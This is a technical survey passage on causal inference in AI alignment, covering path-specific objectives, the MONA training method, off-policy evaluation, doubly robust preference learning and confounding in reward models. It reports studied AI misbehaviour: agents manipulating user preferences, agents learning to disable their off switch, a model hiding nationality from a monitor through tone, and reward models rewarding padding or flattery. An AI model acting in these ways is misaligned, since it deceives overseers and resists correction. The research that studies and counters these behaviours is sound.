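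Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective in a tiny game. An agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is too slow and earns only a small reward, and a person is blocking the short route beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Earn 1; game ends | Earn 1; game ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Earn 10; game ends |
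| Push the person | Person falls in; earn 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and scores 10. If the designers had thought to deduct 11 for pushing, this behaviour would score −1. The other agent treats the person's position as delicate. When it evaluates a push, it calculates its score as if the person were still on the path, so the short way would score nothing. It takes the long way and scores 1.

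In a second version, the agent has a 10% chance at each step of acting at random, so it sometimes pushes the person by accident. When that happens, it takes the short way, because the person really is in the river. It earns 1.43 on average, or 0.9 with the penalty counted. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility usually desirable, since the agent responds to changes in the delicate state without trying to cause them. But the method removes the motive to help as well as the motive to harm. The agent would ignore a bonus for pulling the person out, because its score is calculated as if it could not affect their position.

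The paper acknowledges that a penalty would have been simpler here, but the objective is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write one.

### A recommender whose users keep changing

The second test used a simulated content recommender that David Krueger and colleagues built in 2020, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step the simulation samples users, with loyal types appearing more often. A small neural network picks an article type for each user and earns a reward of 1 if the user clicks. Users who click become more loyal, and all users become more interested in whatever they just saw.

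The networks learn to predict clicks, and every 10 steps the simulation replaces the worst of them with copies of the best. This copying creates the bad incentive, because a network does better if its users' tastes have become predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They then changed the score that determined which networks were copied, calculating it as if preferences had followed a default course. They tried three defaults: the original preferences, the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and a rule under which each user's favourite topic slowly gained appeal.

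Across 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the random-recommendation default slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger's own remedy, which moved the networks to different users at every step, slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more of it.

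None of the methods stopped the drift. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed the simulated users' tastes somewhat, because they came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender changed their tastes faster, since it kept showing them the same topics. The simulated preferences were not stable, so removing the incentive to manipulate them was not enough to protect them. Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that political preferences may be more stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. They add that stability looks hard to prove, although one example is enough to prove a system unstable.

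### What experiments cannot reveal

Pearl ended his 2001 paper by asking which path-specific effects researchers can learn from data. Avin and colleagues solved the problem four years later. Even with every possible experiment, researchers cannot identify the effect if an open path leads from the cause to some variable W, and both an open path and a blocked path lead from W to the outcome. They call W a "recanting witness" because, like a witness who changes their story, it has to behave along one path as if the patient took the drug and along the other as if the patient did not.

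Pneumonia is such a witness in the AZT example. Its direct effect on survival should be what it is with the drug, but its effect on antibiotics should be what it would be without the drug. To combine the two, researchers need to know how often the same patient would get pneumonia both with and without the drug, in only one of those cases, or in neither. Suppose a trial finds pneumonia in one third of untreated patients and two thirds of treated ones. It could be that a third get it either way, a third only with the drug and a third never, or that the drug protects everyone who would otherwise have had pneumonia and gives it to everyone else. Both explanations fit the trial, and Avin and colleagues' proof relies on a pair of models with this pattern. Painkillers don't cause this problem, because headaches affect survival only through them and so never need two values at once.

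An agent that acts repeatedly will usually face the same obstacle. For example, a recommendation today affects whether a user returns tomorrow, and that visit both produces clicks, which count towards the reward, and shapes the user's preferences, which are the delicate state. The objective combines the visits that the recommendation would cause with the preferences that would have followed from the visits under the default, and nobody can observe one user in both situations. The problem disappears if the agent acts only once and the delicate state does not depend on other things the action changes.

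The 2022 paper gets Avin's condition backwards, saying that an effect is unidentifiable when there is no such witness. This looks like a slip, since the paper then correctly gives such a witness as the reason its own effects are unidentifiable.

Farquhar and colleagues accept the limit for two reasons. In a simulator, designers can run the same situation twice with identical random factors to learn what the delicate state would have been. Without a simulator, a rough estimate still removes the incentive, because any estimate that doesn't depend on the agent's action leaves no path from the action to the delicate state. A bad estimate makes the agent misjudge its options but gives it no reason to manipulate anyone.

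That defence is right about incentives, but an agent can still do damage by misjudging, like the recommender whose preference model came from users who were already angry. Designers also don't have a simulator of real users, so they would be relying on an approximation in the example that motivates the paper.

### The same objective in medicine

Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018), in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, had already optimised decisions for a path-specific effect. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) had defined decision rules that act along only some pathways, and Nabi and colleagues worked out how to learn good ones from records of HIV patients in Nigeria. HIV drugs can fail because they do not work or because they are so toxic that patients skip doses. The team looked for the rule f that would choose the best drug for each patient if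 adherence stayed at the level of an easily tolerated reference drug a′. With w for the patient's characteristics, m for adherence and Y for the outcome, they maximise

Σ E(Y | f(w), m, w) × P(m | a′, w) × P(w),

where the sum runs over w and m.

The team can estimate every term in this formula from patient records if there is no unmeasured confounding. This works because they block only arrows that leave the treatment. Avin and colleagues had shown that every effect experiments can identify is equivalent to one defined by blocking only such arrows. To remove an agent's incentive, Farquhar and colleagues also had to block arrows that start further downstream, such as the one from a user's visits to their preferences, which meant giving up identifiability.

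The hypothetical worlds also serve different purposes. In the HIV research, it is a world that doctors might hope to bring about by helping patients keep to their treatment. If adherence stayed poor, a rule designed for that world could lead to bad treatment choices. In alignment, the mismatch with the real world is deliberate, because designers want the agent to act as if it lacked a power it has.

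The 2022 paper cites this work but wrongly describes it as limited to a single time step. Nabi and colleagues' simplest example has one decision, but their general method allows any number. The paper also lists Nabi under her first name. It does draw explicitly on causal inference, and cites three works written or co-written by Shpitser, who had sent Everitt references on such policies in a forum thread.

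### From delicate state to short-sighted training

Some standard learning algorithms ignore certain effects of an agent's actions without anyone intending it. Everitt and colleagues studied agents that a user can override or switch off. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, estimates values as if the agent's next action will go ahead as chosen, so it ignores interruptions. In small simulated worlds, Q-learning agents did not learn to disable their off switch. Methods such as evolutionary search, which take every effect into account, favoured agents that disabled the switch and obscured what they would do.

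*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applied the path-specific objective to two simple games, removing the paths through which deception benefited the agent. It compared this with "shielding", in which a monitor replaces an unsafe policy with a safe one.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to language models, using a Google DeepMind method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

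MONA shares a first author with the 2022 paper and thanks Everitt for conversations about applying causal influence diagrams. It uses these diagrams to prove that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards. But it cites the 2022 paper only once, in a list of work on incentives. MONA's objective ignores everything that happens after the current step, while the 2022 paper's objective ignores one part of the world at every step. MONA therefore needs no default action and no estimate of what would have happened otherwise, so the recanting witness does not arise. Both papers claim the recommender with the frozen preference model as a special case.

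In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that the right answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. The model had learned to pass on nationality through its tone: when the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the rewritten text described the same finances more doubtfully. Under MONA, the model's score was about the best possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its performance.

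MONA's protection depends on approval being independent of real outcomes, much as a path-specific objective depends on a default that the agent's action does not affect. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the tone of the summaries again signalled nationality. MONA also does not prevent misbehaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattering the overseer.

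In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because it prevents an agent from learning brilliant strategies that its overseers cannot understand, as well as harmful ones. Their example is the 37th move in the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against Lee Sedol. Top players at first mistook the move for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

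## How far has alignment adopted off-policy evaluation?

Nabi and colleagues looked for better HIV treatment rules in records of drugs that doctors had already prescribed. Reinforcement learning researchers work on a similar problem called off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well a new decision rule, or policy, would do using only data gathered under the old one. A company could apply it to its chatbot's logs to estimate how much harm a changed version would cause before any user tries it.

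### Reweighting the logs

Survey statisticians worked on this problem first. If a survey deliberately includes too many people from small towns, its raw average will be wrong for the country. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed dividing each person's answer by that person's probability of selection, so that someone with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten people.

The same correction works for the invented safety-prompt logs. As before, L is the user type, A the setting of the prompt and Y a harmful chat. Write π₀(A | L) for the propensity under the operators' habits, and π(A | L) for the probability that the new policy would choose the same setting. The estimated rate of harm under the new policy is

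(1/n) Σ [π(Aᵢ | Lᵢ) / π₀(Aᵢ | Lᵢ)] × Yᵢ,

where the sum runs over all n chats. For the policy "always on", the top of the fraction is 1 for chats that had the prompt and 0 for the rest. Operators switched the prompt on for 80% of risky users and 20% of ordinary ones, so the estimate is

(160/0.8 + 4/0.2) / 2,000 = 11%,

the same answer that adjustment gave. The company can reuse the logs for other policies. If only risky users got the prompt, the estimate would be (160/0.8 + 32/0.8) / 2,000 = 12%.

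James Robins extended such methods to treatments that change over time. A doctor may switch a patient's drug at every visit, depending on how the patient responded to the previous drug. Robins's approach weights each patient's data by a product with one factor for each visit. Léon Bottou and colleagues later applied causal reasoning and reweighting to online advertising in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2013). They described the system that places advertisements on Microsoft's Bing search engine as a structural causal model. By slightly randomising some of its settings and reweighting the logs, they could estimate what other settings would have done.

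### Combining weights with predictions

An analyst could instead build an outcome model q(L, A), which predicts the rate of harm for each type of user and setting, and average its predictions for the new policy. This is called the direct method. It needs no propensities, but it is only as good as the model. The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct method and uses weighting to correct its errors:

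(1/n) Σ { q(Lᵢ, π) + [π(Aᵢ | Lᵢ) / π₀(Aᵢ | Lᵢ)] × [Yᵢ − q(Lᵢ, Aᵢ)] },

where q(L, π) is the model's average prediction for that user if the new policy chooses the setting.

Suppose the outcome model is bad and predicts 10% harm for everyone. Among risky users with the prompt on, it expects 80 harmful chats, but there were 160. Among ordinary users it expects 20, but there were 4. The correction is

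(80/0.8 − 16/0.2) / 2,000 = 1 percentage point,

which brings the estimate back to 11%.

Now suppose the outcome model is right, predicting 20% for risky users and 2% for ordinary ones, but the analyst wrongly believes that operators used the prompt half the time for everybody. Weighting alone would give 16.4%, the misleading raw figure. The doubly robust estimate is still 11%, because the model's errors sum to zero within each group, and applying the same wrong weight to everyone doesn't change that.

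The analyst therefore needs only one of the two models to be right. If both are wrong, the correction can make the estimate worse. With the 10% outcome model and the 50% propensities, the doubly robust estimate is 16.4%, whereas the outcome model alone would have been off by only one percentage point.

### A dispute about propensity scores

In 1997 Robins and Ya'acov Ritov devised an example to show that analysts should not ignore propensities they know. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives a simplified version. A researcher has records of n = 1,000 people, each with 100,000 characteristics x, and wants to know how common some outcome is in the population. Measuring the outcome is expensive, so the researcher tosses a biased coin for each person and measures the outcome only if it lands heads. The researcher chooses each coin's probability of heads, the propensity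 π(x), and keeps it above a fixed minimum. Weighting each measured outcome by 1/π(x) gives an estimate whose typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, however complicated the relationship between the characteristics and the outcome.

A Bayesian analysis can go badly wrong here. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible relationships between x and the outcome, and updates it according to how well each relationship predicts the data. The coins' known biases multiply the probability of the data under every relationship by the same number, so they cancel out. Unless the prior links the outcome to the biases, the updated probabilities, called the posterior, do not depend on π(x). With so many characteristics, data on 1,000 people reveal almost nothing about anyone who differs from them, so updating hardly changes a flexible prior. Robins and Ritov proved that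 no estimator that does not use π(x) can be uniformly consistent, which means that however large the sample, the estimator will be far off for some population.

Members of LessWrong argued about this example at least twice. One discussion followed *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, a post by a statistician who had lost faith in the idea of a single prior for everything. A defender of Bayesian reasoning, apparently the MIRI researcher Nate Soares, compared the problem to estimating how much treasure lies under an island from a few reports by spies. He reasoned that if the reports give almost no information about the rest of the island, a definite estimate of the total must usually be wrong.

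Another commenter told the defender that the weighted estimate does converge on the right answer. It can do so because it estimates only the average, not what lies at each spot, much as a pollster can learn a country's average opinion without predicting any particular voter's. The defender then said that if someone might have hidden the treasure where the spies had most trouble looking, his prior should depend on π(x), and that a Bayesian with that prior would succeed. His critic replied that the problem was not contrived and "comes up constantly" in causal inference, but was content as long as the defender used whatever worked.

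The second discussion was less careful. It followed an October 2019 post on medical evidence by Anders_H, who has a Harvard doctorate in epidemiological methods. To explain why causal researchers are wary of Bayesian methods, he recommended *On Bayesian estimation of marginal structural models*, a letter to a statistics journal by Robins, Hernán and Wasserman (2014). Another member replied that he had found the mistake in it within ten minutes. In his reading, the letter shows that the quantity of interest does not depend on the propensities when the true parameters are known, then wrongly concludes that an estimate does not depend on them either. Anders_H said he would be surprised if these authors had made such an error, but that he could not judge this himself.

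The member's objection misreads the letter. Robins and colleagues discuss what a Bayesian should conclude from data when the true parameters are unknown. They show that if the prior treats outcomes and propensities as independent, the posterior does not depend on the propensities. The coins affect whose outcomes the researcher records, but given those records, their biases don't change the posterior. Robins and colleagues also consider priors that link outcomes and propensities, and agree that the propensities then matter.

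His critics might still ask why anyone would choose an independent prior. Robins and colleagues imagine the world's leading heart expert analysing data from a general epidemiologist, who studied heart attacks and oversampled patients he thought were at high risk. She expects his sampling to track the true risks, because he has read the experts, but she learns nothing new about hearts from seeing his exact sampling rule. Her prior is therefore independent, and if she follows it, she will discard the information that would have given her a good estimate.

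The blog post *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) defends Bayesian statistics more persuasively. It fits an ordinary Bayesian model, then uses the known sampling probabilities to work out what new samples from the same population would look like. The result is almost exactly Horvitz and Thompson's estimate. According to the post, neither side is wrong, because a posterior describes the data and an analyst always needs further information to connect it to a population. Robins and Wasserman call efforts like this "frequentist pursuit" and see no point in them, since the simpler method was available from the start. Both sides use the sampling probabilities, but they still disagree about which calculations should be called Bayesian.

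A company with chat logs is in a situation close to the example, but the invented logs had only two types of user. A real chat is a long text that no other chat repeats, so nearly all of an outcome model's predictions would be extrapolations. If the company randomised its safety prompt and recorded the probabilities, it could estimate the prompt's average effect without relying on those predictions.

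### Why language models are harder

If the policy under evaluation is the language model itself, its action is a whole answer. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every choice. Developers who keep the old model can therefore compute the exact propensity of any answer it wrote. This makes evaluation easier in this respect than in medicine, where epidemiologists have to estimate how likely doctors were to prescribe each treatment.

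But those probabilities multiply. If a new model is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to write each token of a 100-token answer, that answer gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A few such answers could determine the whole estimate. Suppose instead that the new model makes each token either 10% more likely or 10% less likely, with equal probability. A common rule of thumb estimates how many fresh answers a log is worth by dividing the number of logged answers by their average squared weight. For 100-token answers, the divisor is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, which is tolerable. For 1,000-token answers, it is about 21,000, so a log of 21,000 answers would be worth roughly one fresh answer.

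Reweighting also provides no evidence about behaviour missing from the logs. If the old model never helped anyone write malicious code, reweighting its logs cannot show how often the new one does. An outcome model would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolation. The method is therefore weakest in the cases that matter most for safety, because developers worry about abilities and habits that earlier models lacked.

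Hidden confounders are also a problem when logs come from a deployed product. The old model's probabilities are the right propensities only if the log includes everything the model saw, and they do not account for choices that people made, such as which users got a safety prompt. Human preference data can also have hidden confounders.

### What alignment uses instead

Developers can avoid much of this trouble by running the new model on old prompts, which takes little compute. They don't have people's judgements of the new answers, so in RLHF they use a reward model to predict them. Off-policy evaluation researchers call this the direct method, and it does not correct for the reward model's mistakes.

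Probability ratios do appear in the training step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method long used for RLHF, has the model write a batch of answers and then updates it several times on that batch. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly out-of-date policy. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and let G be an estimate of how much better than expected that choice turned out. PPO maximises the average of

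min[ρG, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × G],

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, once a good token has become 20% more likely, the model gains nothing on that batch by making it likelier still.

PPO's probability ratio is a form of inverse propensity weighting. Exact weighting would multiply the ratios for all the tokens in an answer, whereas PPO uses one token's ratio at a time and does not account for how the update changes the preceding text. The approximation is reasonable because the two policies are nearly identical and the developers soon collect a new batch. The ratio is not evidence of borrowing from causal inference, because physicists were already using the same idea, importance sampling, in simulations around the middle of the twentieth century.

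Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works offline, from a fixed set of comparisons. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, set out the derivation. RLHF usually maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from a reference model. The best policy π for a reward r then gives an answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Turning this around gives

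r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x.

The standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences assumes that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards. When the reward is written in terms of the policy, the term that depends only on the prompt cancels in that difference, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons without training a reward model.

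| Off-policy evaluation | Alignment | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | Reference model's probability of an answer | The same quantity, if the reference model wrote the logged answers |
| Outcome model | Reward or preference model | The same role, predicting judgements nobody collected |
| Inverse propensity weight | Ratio in PPO | The same ratio, for one token at a time |
| Capping large weights | Clipping in PPO | Both accept some bias for stability, but PPO's clipping also limits how far each update goes |
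| No counterpart | Log ratio in DPO | The same ratio, but it acts as a reward instead of a weight |

### Doubly robust alignment

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out that PPO depends on the reward model and DPO on the reference model, with no fallback if that model is wrong. They add that both methods usually assume Bradley–Terry preferences, which real people may violate, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The team, which includes statisticians at the London School of Economics, borrows explicitly from causal inference. They compare the reference model to a propensity score and the reward function to an outcome regression, and cite dozens of papers from the causal literature. They name one earlier attempt to bring doubly robust methods to language-model training, by Lin and others, which used a numerical score for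 each answer instead of comparisons.

In their set-up, a reference model writes two answers, Y₁ and Y₂, to each prompt X, and a person says which is better. Z is 1 if the person prefers Y₁ and 0 otherwise. The estimand is the probability that people would prefer an answer from a new policy π to one from the reference model. Let g be a preference model that predicts the chance of the first answer winning, and let w(y) = π(y | X) / π_ref(y | X). The estimate is the average over the data of

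D + ½ [w(Y₁) − w(Y₂)] × [Z − g(X, Y₁, Y₂)],

where D is the direct method's estimate, found by having the new policy write answers and using g to compare them with the logged ones. If people liked Y₁ more than g predicted, and the new policy favours Y₁, the estimate goes up.

In an invented example, a reference model gives careful answers half the time and careless ones half the time, and people prefer careful to careless answers in 80% of comparisons. A new policy is careful 90% of the time. People would prefer its answers to the reference model's 62% of the time, counting two answers of the same kind as an even match. If the preference model always predicts 50%, D is 50%. The correction gives careful answers a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and careless ones a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and it adds 12 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 62%.

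Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value if either the preference model or the reference model is correct. Its bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it is very small when both are fairly accurate. If both are correct, no regular estimator does better in large samples. They then train a policy to maximise this estimate, minus the usual penalty for departing from the reference model, and call the method DRPO. When Bradley–Terry holds, their bound on how far DRPO falls short of the best policy contains the product of the reward error and the reference error. The bound for PPO contains the reward error itself, and the bound for DPO contains the reference error itself. These are upper limits on how badly each method can do, so they do not show that DRPO always performs better.

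The proofs also assume that the weights never exceed some constant. For long answers that constant could be extremely large, and in practice Xu and colleagues clip the weights. Clipping weakens the protection because it leaves part of the preference model's error uncorrected. In the invented example, capping the weights at 1.5 would give an estimate of about 60% instead of 62%.

To test the estimator, Xu and colleagues used a model that writes film reviews, with an automatic sentiment classifier in place of human judges. This let them calculate the new policy's true win rate against the reference, which was 68.1%. They made the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the reference model wrong by substituting a version without the relevant training. Across 500 simulations, the estimator's error was much smaller when at least one model was right than when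 both were wrong. With both wrong, the error was large and barely fell beyond 800 comparisons.

They also trained models with DRPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the available reference model was known to be a poor match for the data, DRPO clearly beat PPO and DPO. It also beat seven variants of DPO, winning between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons. Results on general dialogue were more mixed. With a Bradley–Terry preference model, DRPO won 57% of comparisons with PPO and was about level with DPO. With a more flexible preference model, it came first on prompts like those in training, but only matched the DPO variants designed for noisy labels on a broader set of instructions.

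GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo judged these contests, so the results show what other language models prefer. The contests also tested whether summaries were good and replies were helpful, not whether they were harmful. The film-review experiment is better evidence for the theory, though a preference model that guesses at random is an extreme case of failure. In practice both models will usually be somewhat wrong, and the safety-prompt example shows that double robustness does not guarantee an improvement in that case.

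Sahu and Wells use "robust" in a different sense. They want a model to keep working when its users' preferences differ from those in the training data, so they optimise for the worst case among preference distributions within a set distance of the data. One of their three algorithms uses importance weights, but these give more weight to the examples on which the model does worst, rather than to those a new policy would be more likely to produce. They cite work on off-policy evaluation as part of a broader statistical approach to reinforcement learning.

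### Safety limits with a stated confidence

An estimate of 11% does not tell a company how far wrong it might be. Philip Thomas and colleagues addressed this in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019. They wanted users of a learning algorithm to be able to name a kind of behaviour they would not accept and a tolerable risk of getting it. If g measures how far a policy exceeds the limit, the algorithm must satisfy

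P(g(policy learned from the data) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ might be 5%. It does so by splitting the data. It chooses a candidate policy with one part and uses the other to calculate a cautious upper limit on the harm. If the limit is too high, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a policy. When the data come from an older policy, the test relies on importance weights. One of their demonstrations adjusted insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients without making dangerously low blood sugar more common.

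Suppose the chatbot company would accept "always on" only if it were 95% confident that harm would not exceed the current rate, which is 256 chats in 2,000, or 12.8%. Treat all 2,000 chats as the held-out part. The smallest propensity is 0.2, so a single chat can count for as much as 5. Hoeffding's inequality, which Robins and Wasserman also use for their example, then gives an upper limit of

11% + 5 × √(ln 20 / 4,000) = 24.7%.

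The company would get no solution, and it would need about 116,000 chats for the policy to pass. A rougher calculation, which assumes that the average follows a bell curve, puts the limit at 12.5%, so the policy passes. This calculation makes better use of the data, but its 95% confidence level is only approximate. Hoeffding's inequality would be useless for whole answers from a language model, where one weight might be 13,800 instead of 5.

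Alignment researchers, including Thomas himself, have adopted part of this approach. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Yaswanth Chittepu, Thomas and colleagues train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They optimise a language model for helpfulness under a deliberately strict limit on its harm score, then test whether an upper confidence bound on that score is acceptable. They applied the method to three small language models with up to about three billion parameters.

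The paper keeps the confidence test and the option of rejecting a policy, but it estimates harm with the direct method, using the cost model to score the candidate's answers instead of reweighting an old model's logs. The guarantee therefore covers sampling error in those scores but not the cost model's mistakes. If the language model learned to write harmful answers that the cost model rated as harmless, it could pass the test at any level of confidence.

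## What changes when human preference data are treated as observational data?

Doubly robust methods correct a preference model by checking it against comparisons people already made. Those comparisons are observational data, because nobody assigned the prompts at random and the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in many ways. A reward model can therefore predict people's choices accurately without learning what caused them.

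### How length gets into the reward

Developers usually fit a reward model to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the rewards of two answers to a prompt x into the probability that one beats the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer wins 73% of the time if its reward is 1 higher than the other's, and 88% of the time if it is 2 higher. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all comparisons.

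That sum leaves out why people preferred the winning answer. Suppose people always choose the better answer, and in 80% of comparisons it is also the longer one, because careful writers cover more points. A model that only counted words would predict 80% of the choices, and a chatbot trained on its scores would learn to pad its answers. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) cites one study that found a strong correlation between reward scores and length, and another that found answers grew longer after training with PPO.

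People might also like some of these features for their own sake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one of the two answers used a structured format such as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. If people chose these answers because of the lists, a reward model that favours lists has learned a real cause of human choices, and developers must decide whether they want the model to reward it. If lists were merely more common in better answers, the model has learned to reward something that accompanies quality but didn't cause people's choices.

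### Texts as treatments

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the problem in terms of potential outcomes. The treatment is a prompt x with two answers, y and y′, and the outcome is a person's choice between the answers, L. Each person has a potential choice L(x; y, y′) for every prompt and pair of answers they might have seen, but developers observe only the choice for the texts that person saw. They need to predict the other choices because a language model in training keeps producing answers that nobody has judged.

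The paper makes three assumptions that the safety-prompt calculation also needed: the recorded choice is the person's potential choice for the texts they saw, nothing hidden affects both the texts and the choice, and every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing (positivity). Together they imply

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′],

so the observed frequencies have a causal meaning. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do not list the usual further assumption of no interference, but their notation relies on it, since each potential choice depends only on the texts in that comparison. A labeller who has just read ten long answers might judge the eleventh differently.

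Positivity is unrealistic for whole texts, because most exact pairs of answers appear once or never. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that a limited set of underlying features, such as topic, truthfulness and conciseness, determines the reward, and they require positivity only for those features. Developers can then predict the choice between two new answers from earlier choices between answers with the same features. The prompt's features matter too, since people want a summary to be more concise than a story. But developers don't have a complete list of the features, and a model that learns them from unlabelled text may find the wrong ones.

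One of the paper's experiments shows what happens when two features are highly correlated. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, has scores for how truthful each answer is and how well it follows instructions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated choices from a known reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons, with correlations between the two features ranging from 0 to 0.9, and trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models without the scores as inputs.

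As the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following rose, accuracy on new pairs like those in training fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Only these conflicting pairs show how much each feature matters. If the differences in scores follow a bell curve, conflicting pairs make up half the data at a correlation of 0 but only 14% at 0.9. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. A large enough sample would solve this problem, because some conflicting pairs remain at every correlation tested.

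### Users who judge answers to their own prompts

Companies often collect preferences from users who type a question, see two answers and pick one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the same trait can then affect both the question and the choice. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions and also tend to prefer technical answers. More data would not solve this confounding. Their paper describes itself as the first to identify and address the problem in preference learning.

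Suppose experts prefer the more technical of two answers 80% of the time and other users 30% of the time, whatever the question. Experts write 90% of the specialised questions and 10% of the everyday ones. The data will then show users preferring the technical answer 75% of the time on specialised questions and 35% of the time on everyday ones. A reward model trained on these data will learn an effect of question type on preference, although each user's preference is the same for both types of question.

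The 75% figure is correct for the people who currently ask specialised questions, but it would be far too high for patients who start asking them after a rare diagnosis, because they would choose the technical answer only 30% of the time. A developer who knows who the experts are can make a separate prediction for each group. A developer who doesn't know could assign questions to judges at random. If half the judges were experts, they would prefer the technical answer 55% of the time for both kinds of question, which is the correct average across the two groups but not the rate for either experts or non-experts.

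Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In one part, people wrote requests for help and judged which answer was more helpful. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and judged which answer was less harmful. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for each part based on the other part's goal. Using these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the type of prompt matched the judge's goal across six training sets of 30,000 comparisons.

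They compared three reward models, all of which used the judge's goal. The plain one took the goal as an extra input. The second had a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each goal. The third added an adversary, a small network trained to predict the goal from the shared representation, while the representation was trained to make that prediction fail. This was meant to stop the reward from depending on the type of prompt. Van der Schaar had co-written a 2020 paper that used adversarial training to estimate treatment outcomes, so the ideas from causal inference came through a shared author as well as citations.

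| Prompts matching the judge's goal in training | Plain model | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The percentages show accuracy on new prompts that did not match the judge's goal, where guessing would score 50%. The adversary helped most when confounding was strong but some overlap remained. The bottom row corresponds to the original dataset, which has no overlap, and there the causal designs did slightly worse than the plain model. The experiment also made the task easier than usual, because a company rarely knows its users' goals.

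User actions such as clicking and copying add a different bias. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train reward models on such actions. They assume that users copy an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act. Suppose users like 80% of answers to factual questions and 80% of answers in casual chat, but copy 50% of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the chat answers they like. The copy rates would be 40% and 4%, even though users were equally satisfied with both.

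The paper uses potential outcomes to set up the problem and trains one model of liking and another of acting. But a 4% copy rate could also mean that users liked 5% of the answers and copied 80% of those. The paper's proof that its training objective is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities of liking and acting are already correct, which copy rates alone cannot show.

### Rewriting an answer twice

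Developers may also want to know what a finished reward model responds to. Comparing its average scores for long and short answers would mix the effect of length with the effect of everything that accompanies length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, instead define the effect of an attribute as

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where R is the model's score, and Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute. Victor Veitch, the Chicago statistician, is one of the authors, and two funders of AI safety work, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, supported the research.

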